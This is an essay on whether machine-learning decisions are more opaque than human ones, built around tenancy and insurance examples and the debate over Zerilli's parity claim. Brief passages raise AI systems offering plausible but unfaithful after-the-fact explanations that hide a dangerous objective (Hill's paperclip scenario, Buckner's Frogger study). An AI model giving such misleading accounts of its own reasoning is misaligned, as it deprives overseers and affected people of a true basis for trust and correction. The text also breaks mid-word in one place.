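# Is a machine-learning decision more opaque than a human one?

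## What it means for a decision to be opaque

A decision is opaque when the people concerned cannot find out how it came about. Landlords, banks, courts, hospitals and public offices use computer models to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them. Programmers usually build these models by machine learning, in which a program derives the rules from records of past cases instead of having programmers write them. Critics often object that nobody can understand how such a model reaches a decision. They assume that people can understand a decision when another person makes it, but philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether this is true.

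Suppose a woman applies to rent a flat from a housing association, and a letting officer turns her down. She sends the same papers to a second association, where a trained model turns her down. She can telephone the officer, who tells her that her income was low for the rent and that she had missed a loan payment. If she asks whether the missed payment made the difference, the officer will probably answer, but she cannot check that the answer is right. The second association sends her a letter with her score of 4.5 and the pass mark of 5, and its staff can tell her nothing more. But it could run her application through the model again without the missed payment and see whether the result changes. The first association cannot do the same with its officer, because the officer remembers the original file.

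### How a trained model reaches a decision

Suppose the model is a weighted sum of three factors:

score = 2.0 × (income ÷ rent) + 0.5 × (years in present job) − 1.5 × (missed payments)

The applicant earns 2.5 times the rent, has been in her job for two years and has missed one payment. Her score is 5.0 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 4.5.

The weights come from the association's records of past tenants, which show the same three figures for each tenant and whether the tenant kept up with the rent. Training starts from provisional weights and corrects them case by case. Suppose the weights are 2.0, 0.5 and −0.2, and the next tenant earned three times the rent, had one year in the job and had missed four payments. The score is 6.0 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 5.7, which is a pass, yet this tenant fell into arrears. The program therefore subtracts a tenth of each figure from the matching weight, which leaves 1.7, 0.4 and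 −0.6. The same tenant now scores 3.1 and fails. The weight on missed payments changes most because four is the largest of the three figures. When a tenant who kept up with the rent gets a failing score, the program raises the weights instead. After many passes through the records, the association stops training with weights that nobody chose, in this example 2.0, 0.5 and −1.5.

Anyone who can do arithmetic can read the result. Without the missed payment, the applicant would have scored 6.0. Either one more year in the job or an income of 2.75 times the rent would have brought her score to exactly 5.

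A neural network cannot be read the same way. Its inputs first feed one or more middle layers of small units, and only then the output. Each unit forms its own weighted sum and passes it through a function that is not a straight line. Imagine one unit that subtracts years in the job from missed payments and passes the result on only if it is above zero. For the applicant this gives 1 − 2, so the unit passes on nothing and her missed payment has no effect there. For someone with one missed payment and no time in the job, the unit passes on 1, and the payment counts. How much a missed payment weighs now depends on the rest of the file. A patient reader could still follow one such unit, but real networks are far larger. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* notes that older models for estimating customer risk had hundreds or thousands of weights, while current language and vision models have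 millions or billions.

All the weights in a finished network can be inspected, as de Laat (2017) points out in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, but they do not show how much each input contributed. De Laat contrasts networks with the single decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no splits that anyone can follow from top to bottom. Training several hundred trees on different samples of the data and combining their votes often improves accuracy, but then no single tree accounts for the outcome. Machine-learning models therefore differ in how opaque they are. Researchers have also developed interpretability tools, which use a model's inputs, outputs or internal states to find out what drives its decisions.

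*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of the finished model from the opacity of the learning that produced it. A clerk could replay every correction made to a model with three weights. In a large network, however, each correction changes the conditions for the next, and a small difference at the start of training can grow into a large one. The letting officer also learned from past cases, and she could hardly list which tenants taught her what.

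### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 paper, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell described three sources of opacity in machine learning: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and scale and complexity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, labels them intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

Some decisions are opaque because the people who make them choose to keep them secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, concentrate on this secrecy because they think people overstate technical opacity, since operators can disclose a good deal about even the most complex model. The usual excuses for secrecy are trade secrets and the fear that applicants will game the system. New York City school officials, for example, give both excuses for not telling parents how an algorithm assigns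 pupils to schools by combining priority rules with random numbers. Cofone and Strandburg answer that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions all hold. The criteria must be loose stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to know, applicants must be able to change the features in question, the change must be easy enough to be worth making, and it must raise the score without making the applicant more suitable. A tenant who learns that missed payments count and starts to pay on time is not gaming the system, because paying on time makes the tenant more suitable.

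People also keep the reasons for their decisions secret. The letting officer may follow an unwritten rule against one estate, and juries deliberate behind closed doors. In both cases, someone has decided not to reveal the reasons, and an order to disclose them can remove that obstacle.

A decision can be opaque to someone only because they lack technical skill. The applicant would learn nothing from a printout of the network's weights, but a patient may learn just as little from a pathologist's report, or a litigant from a judgment full of legal terms. An expert can help all three by explaining what the document means.

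Translation does not help when the obstacle is scale and complexity. Burrell argues that optimisation over very many variables does not fit "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) identifies two difficulties. The first is that a competent engineer understands each step, but there are too many connections to go through. The second is that the system has set part of its own program, and possibly no human knows which parts follow from the programmers' instructions and which from statistics in the data. The human counterpart is the brain. An officer with twenty years' experience may have a bad feeling about a file that neither she nor a neurologist can trace to its causes. This comparison does not show how much of a human decision is hidden, which may differ between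 a rental application and a medical scan.

### Opaque to whom

A decision is opaque *to* someone, since whether a person can understand it depends partly on their skill. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that automated decision systems are often opaque to the person affected and, where machine learning is involved, typically opaque to the expert too. Opacity to the person affected and opacity to the expert are different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

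A decision can be more opaque to one party than to another, and four parties matter most. The developer can look up every weight and rerun any case. An auditor may not understand any single weight but can check across ten thousand applications whether the model turned down one group more often than another. A court can order the housing association to hand over its documents and can also question the letting officer under oath, which has no equivalent for a model. The decision subject, the person the decision is about, usually has only the decision letter.

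Any call for transparency therefore has to specify what the organisation should disclose and to whom, as de Laat argues. He would give oversight bodies full access to the data, the building of the model and its use. Affected individuals would get a full explanation of their own decision, and the general public would normally get less, because wider disclosure could compromise privacy, help people game the system or help competitors. Cofone and Strandburg favour more public disclosure. They would start with error rates and outcomes for each social group, which an organisation can publish without creating the same risks of gaming and competition, and would treat large disparities as grounds for demanding more.

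### Explanation and justification

When the applicant asks "why?", she may want an explanation or a justification. An explanation describes what produced the decision, while a justification gives the considerations that support it, whether or not they produced it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, makes the same distinction, describing a justification as an account of why a decision is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) makes a related distinction between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, for which the person acts.

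A decision can have a sound justification without a true explanation, or the reverse. Suppose the letting officer turned the applicant down because he disliked her accent, then wrote in the refusal letter that her income was too low for the rent. If the association does require a higher income, the letter contains a sound justification but a false explanation. Suppose instead that the second association correctly reports that the applicant's postcode lowered her score more than any other factor. That explanation is true, but it doesn't justify the refusal until someone shows that postcodes are a proper ground for refusing a tenancy.

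In everyday speech, people mix the question of how a decision was reached with the question of what justifies it. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) observes that people who ask for an explanation of a decision generally mean the reasons or justifications for it. The paper then defines an explanation more narrowly, as a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a conclusion. Regulators also mix the two questions. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorses ask organisations to state which categories of data went into an automated decision and why they consider those categories pertinent.

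Sources disagree about whether people have a claim to an explanation of a decision or to a justification for it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) reports Henin and Le Métayer's view that an algorithmic system's legitimacy depends on whether its decisions can be justified and contested, and that explainability is not enough. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that a justification shows at most that the outcome was acceptable, which may also be true of a wise dictator's decrees. It adds that people subject to power need to know that whoever holds it had the authority to decide and followed a proper procedure, which requires knowing how the decision came about. This argument applies most strongly to public bodies and less directly to a private landlord, although the applicant with the accent still has an obvious interest in the true explanation.

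### The factual question and the normative one

Whether the officer's decision or the model's is more opaque is a factual question that evidence can answer case by case, but whether both should have to meet the same standard of transparency is a normative question. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) address both in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They are associated with the parity claim, that machine and human decisions are about equally opaque in ordinary cases, and they worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. It is a double standard to demand more transparency from a machine than from a person for the same decision at the same stakes.

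Whether models are more opaque than people and whether they should meet a stricter standard are separate questions. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill does not dispute that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, but denies that the two must therefore be treated equally. Hill argues that the hidden parts of human thinking are fairly stable, uniform and safe, whereas models differ from one another, change fast and may hide new kinds of harm. For instance, a letting officer's prejudices are of a familiar sort, but a model might find a combination of harmless-looking inputs that stands in for ethnicity and that no officer would have thought of. If Hill is right, a stricter rule for machines is fair because it responds to a difference in danger. The argument depends on how uniform and safe human judgment is, which Hill asserts more than demonstrates.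 Someone could also believe that models are more opaque than people, want one standard for both, and conclude that many models fail it.

### Four questions to ask of any decision

"Opaque" covers several failings at once, so it helps to put four narrower questions to the human and the machine alike:

1. Can the process be inspected?
2. Do the stated reasons match the causes?
3. Do they predict the next decision?
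4. Can the person affected use them to challenge the outcome?

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. The three-factor sum does well on the first three, but if the association keeps the formula secret, the applicant still has no basis for contesting the decision. An officer bound by a firm written rule on income gives reasons that predict her next decision very well, though nobody can look inside her head.

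The second question is whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the factors that drove the decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* puts this in two ways: what were the main factors, and would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? It then asks whether a factor was also decisive in another case, which raises the question of prediction. Unfaithful reasons can predict decisions fairly well for a while. If the officer cites missed payments but actually reacts to the postcode, and the two go together in most files, her stated reason will look reliable until she gets a file from a poor district with a perfect payment record.

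The fourth question depends on more than the quality of the reasons. As *Record Sufficiency* puts it, nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that the decision-maker never recorded. Even a complete record doesn't give anyone a right to contest the decision or a procedure for doing so. If the association took the applicant's income from an out-of-date payslip, she needs to learn which figure it used and to reach someone with the power to reverse the decision.

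## The argument that machine decisions are no more opaque than human ones

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan defended the parity claim in a widely cited 2019 paper. They accept that transparency matters and think people should have a legal right to an explanation of an automated decision. But they object to the assumption that a proper explanation has to reveal the system's inner workings, since nobody asks a letting officer or a judge to explain how their brain works.

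Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People ask for the reasons behind a decision so that they can assess it or contest it, and a few sentences on the main considerations are usually enough for that.
2. Human decision-makers supply only reasons of this sort. They do not reveal the mental process behind the decision, and they are often mistaken about it.
3. Institutions accept such reasons from people even when a great deal is at stake.
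4. Machine-learning tools now do some of the same jobs, and their operators can obtain similar reasons from them.
5. Unless something special justifies a difference, the same standard of transparency should therefore apply to both.

Hill summarizes the argument in two premises. The factual premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. The normative premise is that, if this is true, people who call for opaque AI to be more transparent are mistaken.

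### What the brain and the network have in common

Critics who think networks are more opaque than people usually point to the networks' complexity, self-learned rules, and inability to give reasons. Zerilli and colleagues examine whether human beings share each of these features.

The human brain is no easier to follow than a large neural network, in which even an expert cannot disentangle the combined effect of all the connections. Neuroscientists know in general how neurons transmit, excite and inhibit signals, but they cannot trace a particular decision through billions of cells. On one hypothesis, when a person has to weigh several criteria, the brain suppresses the weaker options until one remains. Researchers can measure part of this process, but they cannot observe the stage at which each criterion gets its weight. A judge may write that a defendant's youth counted heavily, but neither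 she nor anyone else can observe how it came to do so.

Learned rules seem to set neural networks apart from older software, which could do only what its programmers had provided for. Neither the developer nor the operator of a trained network knows in advance how it will treat an unfamiliar case. People also have some habits of judgment that they did not choose, and the designers of the first neural networks loosely modeled their systems on the brain.

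Zerilli (2020) makes the comparison more exact in *Explaining machine learning decisions*. He calls a simple regression fathomable because one person can take in the whole model at once. Long rule lists and large collections of decision trees are intelligible because an expert can inspect them piece by piece. He considers neural networks neither fathomable nor intelligible, and says the same of human beings. A complete mathematical description of a network would be correct, but it would not explain why the network reached a given result.

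A remaining objection is that an official can give reasons for a decision when asked, while a network only produces a score. Zerilli and colleagues reply that giving reasons is not the same as revealing the process. People rely much on first impressions and hunches when judging whether a prisoner will reoffend or a borrower will repay, and they readily invent plausible reasons afterwards. The parity claim depends heavily on how often they do this, which is a question for psychology.

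To show that machine decisions are no more opaque than human ones, Zerilli and colleagues have to compare the reasons available for each. The complexity of the brain matters much less to their argument, because two systems can both be too complex to trace and still differ in how well a short account predicts what they will do. For example, a short account will better predict the decisions of a letting officer who follows a firm rule on income than those of one who goes by instinct. The similarity between neurons and network units therefore does not settle the comparison.

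They also deny that bias justifies a stricter standard for machines. They call a bias intrinsic when it is part of a system's structure and rules of operation, or when some input has permanently changed that structure or those rules. A bias is extrinsic when it comes from false information and disappears once someone corrects the information. Racial prejudice in people is often intrinsic, because it is rooted in fear and survives contrary evidence. They think extrinsic bias is the bigger problem in machines. Their example is a face-recognition program that was trained mostly on white faces and might reject Asian applicants' passport photographs because it misclassifies their eyes as closed.

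The distinction does not fit machine learning well. Training data permanently change a model's weights, so by the paper's definition a prejudice learned from them is intrinsic. If the second housing association's model had learned from its records to mark down one district, the association would have to retrain the model, because correcting a single applicant's file would not remove the prejudice. Zerilli and colleagues still have a practical point, since retraining a model is probably easier than removing a lifelong prejudice from an officer, provided that better records exist.

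### Mary's Saturday night

Zerilli and colleagues explain what sort of explanation is good enough by using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining and predicting what something does. From the *physical stance*, one uses physics and chemistry, considering properties such as mass, velocity and the arrangement of molecules. From the *design stance*, one ignores what a thing is made of and looks at how its parts function together. Small children take this stance towards a video recorder when they learn what a sequence of buttons will do. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever makes sense given them.

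Suppose Mary stays home on a Saturday night because she had an expensive week, does not want to break her budget and is saving to buy a home. If her friends ask why, those reasons are a good explanation, although they don't mention her brain. A record of the state of every neuron as she decided would be unmanageable, and her friends would learn less from it. They want to know why she stayed in instead of going out, and they expect only the significant factors. Zerilli and colleagues add that explaining something to someone is a kind of conversation, in which a speaker should say only what is necessary and relevant. An explanation that consisted of thousands of pages of a model's weights would not meet that standard.

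They then claim that official decisions have the same form as Mary's. A judge passing sentence has more beliefs to take into account, about the law and the offender. Courts and other public bodies also may not decide on grounds like personal dislike, though a private person may refuse to move to Auckland for that reason alone. But both kinds of decision start from beliefs and desires, and people explain both in the same vocabulary.

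A person can apply the intentional stance to a machine without thinking that it has a mind. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. An opponent who assumes that it "knows" the rules and the position and "wants" to win can rank its twenty or thirty legal moves from best to worst, and the move it makes will usually be among the best few. Zerilli extends this to a network that sorts prisoners into high and low risk. Suppose researchers find that the network behaves as if it believed that prisoners are high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness, and low-risk if they are well behaved and have few offences. Anyone can then predict that it will class a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender, whose offence is rated 7, as low-risk.

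The Mary example is a favourable case because Mary presumably knows why she stayed in. If she was really avoiding a former boyfriend and had talked herself into worrying about money, the story about her budget would be just as brief and easy to follow, but it would justify her decision without explaining it. Both stories appeal to beliefs and desires, so the intentional stance alone does not show which one gives her actual reason. The 2019 paper does not address this difficulty when it says that the justification of an action takes the form of an intentional explanation.

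Zerilli's later paper partly closes the gap by adding a test. He argues that knowing why someone acted means knowing which factors were actually at work, and that these are the factors from which one could predict the same outcome if events were replayed. An explanation of a machine's decision must therefore be brief and predict what the system does with new inputs much better than chance. He even accepts explanations that do not mention beliefs, if they meet both conditions. In this version, the intentional stance is a convenient way to reach such explanations, and the parity claim no longer depends on it.

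### The House of Lords report

Zerilli and colleagues see a clear case of the double standard in a 2018 report on artificial intelligence by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee accepted that "full technical transparency" is difficult, and possibly impossible, for some systems, and that it is often not helpful. But it thought something close to full transparency was essential in certain safety-critical areas, such as law, medicine and finance. Regulators there should be able to insist on more transparent kinds of AI, even if these are less powerful or less accurate. The committee also thought it unacceptable to deploy a system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. For deep neural networks, this might mean delaying their deployment until researchers find other solutions.

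Zerilli and colleagues point out that human experts in these areas cannot provide technical transparency either. Under the committee's proposal, a hospital might have to replace an accurate network with a simpler but worse system, while still accepting a few sentences of reasons from its doctors. Patients would suffer from mistakes that the network would have avoided.

This criticism works well against the demand for technical transparency but less well against the committee's other requirement, because "satisfactory" could mean satisfactory to the person affected, and Zerilli and colleagues think operators can already give that person useful reasons. If they are right, many networks would meet the requirement, and it would exclude only those whose operators cannot give such reasons.

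### Four ways to explain an insurance quote

Zerilli and colleagues show what such reasons might look like using four styles of explanation from Binns and colleagues, who in 2018 reviewed the technical research on interpretable models and the legal commentary on European data protection law. In the example, a car insurer's model predicts each customer's chance of an accident, and a driver does not qualify for the cheapest tier.

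- An *input influence* explanation lists the factors and marks how strongly each raised or lowered the predicted chance of an accident. The driver's age and experience each get three minus signs, keeping to the speed limit gets one minus, trips at night get two plus signs, and miles per month get one plus.
- A *demographic* explanation gives the share of various groups who qualified for the cheapest tier: 29% of female drivers, 31% of drivers aged 30 to 39, 35% of those with 17 years' experience, 26% of those who regularly drive at night, 21% of those who break the speed limit once in two months, and 15% of those who had one accident that was not their fault.
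- A *case-based* explanation describes a similar customer. Claire was 38, had driven for 18 years, covered 850 miles a month, sometimes broke the speed limit and made a quarter of her trips at night. She had one accident in the following year.
- A *sensitivity* explanation states what would have changed the result. The driver would have qualified if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night, or if she had averaged 700 miles a month or less.

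A sensitivity explanation, which other authors call a counterfactual explanation, is a statement of what would have had to be different to change the decision. Zerilli and colleagues think that this style and the input influence style come closest to the reasons people give one another. They compare the input influence style to a judge's reasons for findings of fact.

The four styles differ in how useful they are to the driver. She learns from the demographic figures that most people with her experience also failed to qualify, but not what counted against her. Claire's accident is a single event, and other drivers just like Claire may have had none. The plus and minus signs show whether each factor counted for or against the driver, but not how far she was from the cheapest tier. The sensitivity explanation gives her something she can check and act on. If the insurer has overstated her mileage,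 she knows the error may have cost her the lower price, and if the figure is right, she can drive less.

The insurer can produce these explanations without examining the network's inner workings, by running slightly altered versions of the driver's file through the model and recording how the result changes. Even a network far too complicated to summarise as a whole may follow a simple pattern for files close to hers. A smaller model that describes this pattern is a post hoc explanation, meaning that something other than the deciding process produces it afterwards. Human reasons often come afterwards too, but nobody can rerun a person's decision to check them.

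### One standard for the same stakes

Zerilli and colleagues argue that the level of scrutiny should depend on the stakes of a decision, regardless of whether a person or a machine makes it. For sensitive work such as parole, social work and medical screening, they propose the strictest regime, which they call the "Rolls Royce standard". It might include independent reviews, annual reports, published reasons, and continuing education for people or software upgrades for machines. For a film recommendation or the ranking of web pages, it may be enough that the person has a qualification or that the system has passed a certification scheme.

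They test this rule against several objections. One is that a single algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court can too, and that in both cases wider effects only raise the stakes. Another is that nobody can dismiss, fine or shame a machine for a mistake. They reply that people need such threats because their motives can lead them astray, and a machine has no motives of that kind.

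A harder objection is that public bodies often decide in groups, where members have to defend their views to one another. Zerilli and colleagues grant that this encourages people to give reasons, but doubt that it guarantees good ones. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people tried to jump the queue for a photocopier. They were let in more often when they added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, than when they gave no reason. Zerilli and colleagues admit that an informal queue is a weak guide to how a tribunal behaves. Their better reply is that one should compare like with like, since a decision by one person is also less transparent than a decision by a committee.

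Zerilli and colleagues concede that a double standard would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and much less discriminatory than people, because there would be little point in adopting machines that were no better than the people they replaced. Regulators could then hold machines to a level that people cannot reach. Zerilli and colleagues add that this does not yet apply to transparency because, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that machines could be made more transparent than people. A critic who can show that machines are easier to make transparent could use the same reasoning to demand more transparency from them.

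### Buckner on unfair comparisons

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that the double standard comes from an inflated idea of how transparent people are. In psychology, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) similarly suggest that people have an illusion of understanding human decisions better than algorithmic ones, partly because they more readily project their own sense of how to decide onto another person.

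The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term *anthropofabulation* for the mistake of measuring animals against an exaggerated picture of human ability. Scientists have, for example, compared children sitting on a carer's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers from behind a plastic screen, and overlooked how much the setting helped the children. Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that critics of neural networks make a similar mistake when they assume that people have direct access to the causes of their own behaviour.

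One of his examples is a technique that alters a picture step by step until it excites a chosen unit in a network as strongly as possible. The resulting images look like nonsense, such as creatures that are part pig and part snail, or part camel and part bird. Researchers got similar images when they applied the technique to a neuron in a live monkey's brain, although people have taken the network images as a sign that networks represent the world in an alien way. Individual brain cells probably do not stand for anything people could name either, so a network is not more opaque than an animal just because its individual units make no sense.

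Buckner also separates the causes of a decision from what would make it acceptable to a listener, much like the distinction between explanation and justification. He describes a program that had learned to play the video game *Frogger*. Researchers recorded what human players said about their own moves and trained a second system to attach similar remarks to the program's moves. Viewers preferred these remarks to a bare announcement of each move. They liked the program's own confidence figures least, although these were closest to the real causes. This counts against accepting an explanation merely because it satisfies the person who receives it. It is also a warning for the parity claim, since operators could meet the human standard with machine explanations that are as pleasant and unfaithful as human ones.

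Buckner concludes that networks have no basic interpretability problem that human minds lack, but he allows that there may be good reasons to demand more from networks than from people.

### Objections to the factual claim

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, deny that every network has reasons that anybody could state. They imagine one that decides whether a picture contains a dog. It has 1,200 inputs, each of them the colour of one pixel, and its verdict depends heavily on a quantity such as

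x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where x₁ is the value of the first pixel, and so on. The formula is perfectly definite, but it matches nothing for which people have a word, such as an ear or a tail, so nobody can say what the network "believes" about dogs. A sensitivity explanation may still be true: if the second pixel had been blue, the network would have reported a dog. In the next picture, however, the colour of that pixel may make no difference. Dennett allows the intentional stance only where it makes a system's behaviour reliably predictable, and here it does not. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a network a "proper" black box.

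They expect the reply that interpretability tools can give an approximate explanation in ordinary words. They answer that this explanation differs from the formula, and that nobody can check whether it is faithful until someone knows what the formula means.

A defender of parity can point out that someone asked why a picture shows a dog will mention the ears and the tail, but cannot report how her visual system combined the light from each part of the picture. Buckner's monkey example suggests that the intermediate steps would make no more sense to her than the formula does. On this view, the fair comparison is between her short answer and a short answer about the network.

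People can also check a short explanation of a network's decision without translating every unit. Zerilli describes an image classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies. An interpretability tool called LIME, which varies the input and tracks the output, revealed that the classifier relied on snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. Anyone can test this explanation by giving the classifier pictures of huskies in snow. If it labels them wolves, the result supports the explanation, regardless of what the units in the middle compute. The explanation also shows that the classifier's decisions rested on a bad reason, since standing in snow does not make an animal a wolf.

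An explanation also does not have to be complete to be useful. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* compares simplified accounts of AI systems to the idealised models of science, which misrepresent their subjects but still help people understand them. This is a fair defence of leaving things out, but it is less convincing when a simplified account names the wrong factor. Zerilli describes a risk model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because the three are correlated in most data, an explanation that cites race might predict the scores quite well. He considers such an explanation valuable because it draws attention to a real correlation. But it would be a poor basis for contesting a high score, because the model's owner could truthfully answer that the model does not use race.

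The argument from proper black boxes shows that a network *could* lack any short, predictive explanation. It does not show how many networks used for real decisions lack one, because Günther and Kasirzadeh invented their example. Zerilli has no measurements either. He asks that explanations of machine decisions predict at least as well as the reasons people give, but concedes that it may be impossible to say how well people's reasons predict. He sees no basis for thinking that mach
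explanations would do worse, partly because the systems he has in mind are too simple to deceive anyone. He limits this claim to supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples. The claim would need a separate defence for a program that composes its own account of what it did.

Two other criticisms concern related claims more than the claim that machine decisions are no more opaque than human ones. Solove and Matsumi (2024) attack what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that human decisions are often awful and machines can decide better. They reply that machines decide in a fundamentally different way and that bias often persists. Zerilli and colleagues need only show that the two kinds of decision are equally opaque, which is possible even if the processes behind them are very different. The difference in process matters more for Zerilli and colleagues' assumption that a network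 can stand in for an official's practical reasoning without changing the kind of decision it is.

While researching her book *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks encountered the bolder view that people are more opaque than machines. Officials and technologists in three parts of the United States told her that nobody can know what goes on in a caseworker's head without using big data to find patterns in caseworkers' decisions. Eubanks finds it "deeply troubling" to regard people as unknowable and machines as transparent (reproduced in Carrigan, 2019, *Humans as blackboxes, machines as transparent*). The parity claim does not support the view she criticises, because it treats people and machines as equally opaque.

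### Objections to a single standard

Another of Günther and Kasirzadeh's arguments concerns the normative step. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 that crashed, killing 189 people. An automatic system for adjusting the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor failed and sent a false reading, the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, one could say that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That description is accurate but incomplete, because it omits the fact investigators most needed to know, that the design allowed a single faulty sensor to bring down an aircraft. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that some machine decisions call for explanations at the level of design.

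The example supports their case less than it seems to. The system on the aircraft followed rules that engineers had written, and it had learned nothing from data. Engineers could read those rules and say exactly why the nose went down, so the accident is not evidence about the opacity of trained networks. It illustrates that people turn to the design stance when a machine breaks down, which is equally true of a lift or a boiler.

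Human behaviour, too, sometimes has a physical explanation rather than one based on the person's intentions. Günther and Kasirzadeh themselves mention patients who swear involuntarily because of a neurological disorder, not because they wish to insult anyone. If a pilot caused an accident, investigators would want to know whether he had been drinking or had gone without sleep. In his solo paper, Zerilli accepts that malfunctions may require a close study of the system's design, and that any attempt to control or improve the system does require one. He wrote it before Günther and Kasirzadeh published theirs, so it is not a reply to them, but it leaves little disagreement between the two sides about aircraft.

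The rest of Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument does not depend on the aircraft example. Everyone in the dispute agrees that a decision should be as transparent as it can reasonably be made. Engineers can change an algorithm's design, and they can specify it far better than anyone can specify a brain's. The people who choose the design are also responsible for it in a way that nobody is responsible for how a colleague's brain is wired. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that machines should by default meet the higher standard. Their argument supplies the claim that Zerilli and colleagues had not found in the literature, that machines have the greater potential for transparency. By the reasoning of the concession, a double standard would follow from that claim.

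The best answer is to ask what the extra transparency would achieve. A full specification of a network helps the engineer who has to repair it, but a woman who was refused a flat would learn almost nothing from it. Günther and Kasirzadeh are vulnerable to this answer because their two arguments support different demands. For true black boxes they rely on design-level explanations, which in a large network would be the very weights and formulas that nobody can interpret. Their default is easier to defend for the records that surround a model, such as the training data, the test results and the choice of what to predict, because organisations can disclose these at modest cost and people can understand them.

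Hill also attacks only the normative step, arguing that the hidden part of human thinking evolved slowly and is more stable, uniform and safe than the hidden part of a model's. Writers who fear that AI could destroy humanity give the extreme case, in which an opaque machine finds that turning the universe into paper clips is the best way to carry out its instructions. No human official would decide to do that, whatever their hidden thinking. The machine's ability to offer plausible reasons afterwards would make things worse by hiding the danger. Hill denies that treating machines more strictly would be a double standard, because a new kind of human who changed as fast as AI systems do, and cared as little about the rest of us, would deserve the same suspicion.

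One reply is that the danger depends on what a system can do. A model that scores tenancy applications can refuse the wrong people, but it cannot turn anything into paper clips. If another system can act widely in the world, the stakes are higher, and it already needs more scrutiny under the rule that standards should rise with the stakes. Buckner, who does not discuss Hill, provides a second reply, which is that people are also ingenious at following the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. He reports that some players of the game *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours on end building and dismantling copper statues of a baseball player because each one earned them a little experience. In describing human thinking as stable and safe, Hill leaves out how people behave under badly designed incentives.

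These replies do not address Hill's more ordinary worry, that models will discriminate in ways nobody thinks to look for. Even when two tenancy decisions have the same stakes for the applicant, it is reasonable to examine an unfamiliar kind of decision-maker more closely than a familiar one. It is less clear whether that examination requires an explanation. An auditor who compared results for different groups would find some new kinds of unfairness without knowing the model's reasons. The auditor would miss a disadvantage to a group they had not thought to compare, but an interpretability tool might then identify the combination of inputs responsible.

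Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe the people they decide about a certain kind of consideration, and that using automated systems sometimes violates this duty. The duty concerns both what decision-makers know and what they do. They count this as a weighty reason against opaque systems, even if the system is accurate and no person would have given a clearer explanation. A defender of parity would have to ask whether the letting officer who goes by a bad feeling about a file gives the applicant due consideration either. If she does not, both decisions violate the duty, and the same standard applies to people and machines.

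Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, thinks that the inner workings of many learning systems are very hard to make transparent, and suggests that where this fails, people should at least have the means to contest the results. He mentions a recruitment tool that Amazon built from many years of applications, mostly from men. The tool learned to mark down CVs with words relating to women, and Amazon eventually scrapped it. A right to contest can work without much transparency when the mistake is factual. The applicant for the flat can prove that her income figure is out of date without knowing how much weight the model gives to income. But if she suspects that the model marks down everyone in her district, she cannot make her case until someone finds out how it uses postcodes.

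## People asked to explain their own choices

The parity claim depends partly on how often people are wrong about their own reasons. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of why one did something a *confabulation*. A letting officer who confabulates believes that the missed payment decided the case when something else did. To catch this mistake, someone would have to know the real cause of the decision, which nobody in an ordinary office knows. Experimenters therefore supply a cause themselves by changing one feature of a situation. They measure whether people's choices change with it, then ask people why they chose as they did.

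### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and added several of their own. In one, they pretended to be running a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, possibly because shoppers like to see everything before they choose. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it could have played a part, virtually everyone denied it.

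In another experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word association task. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

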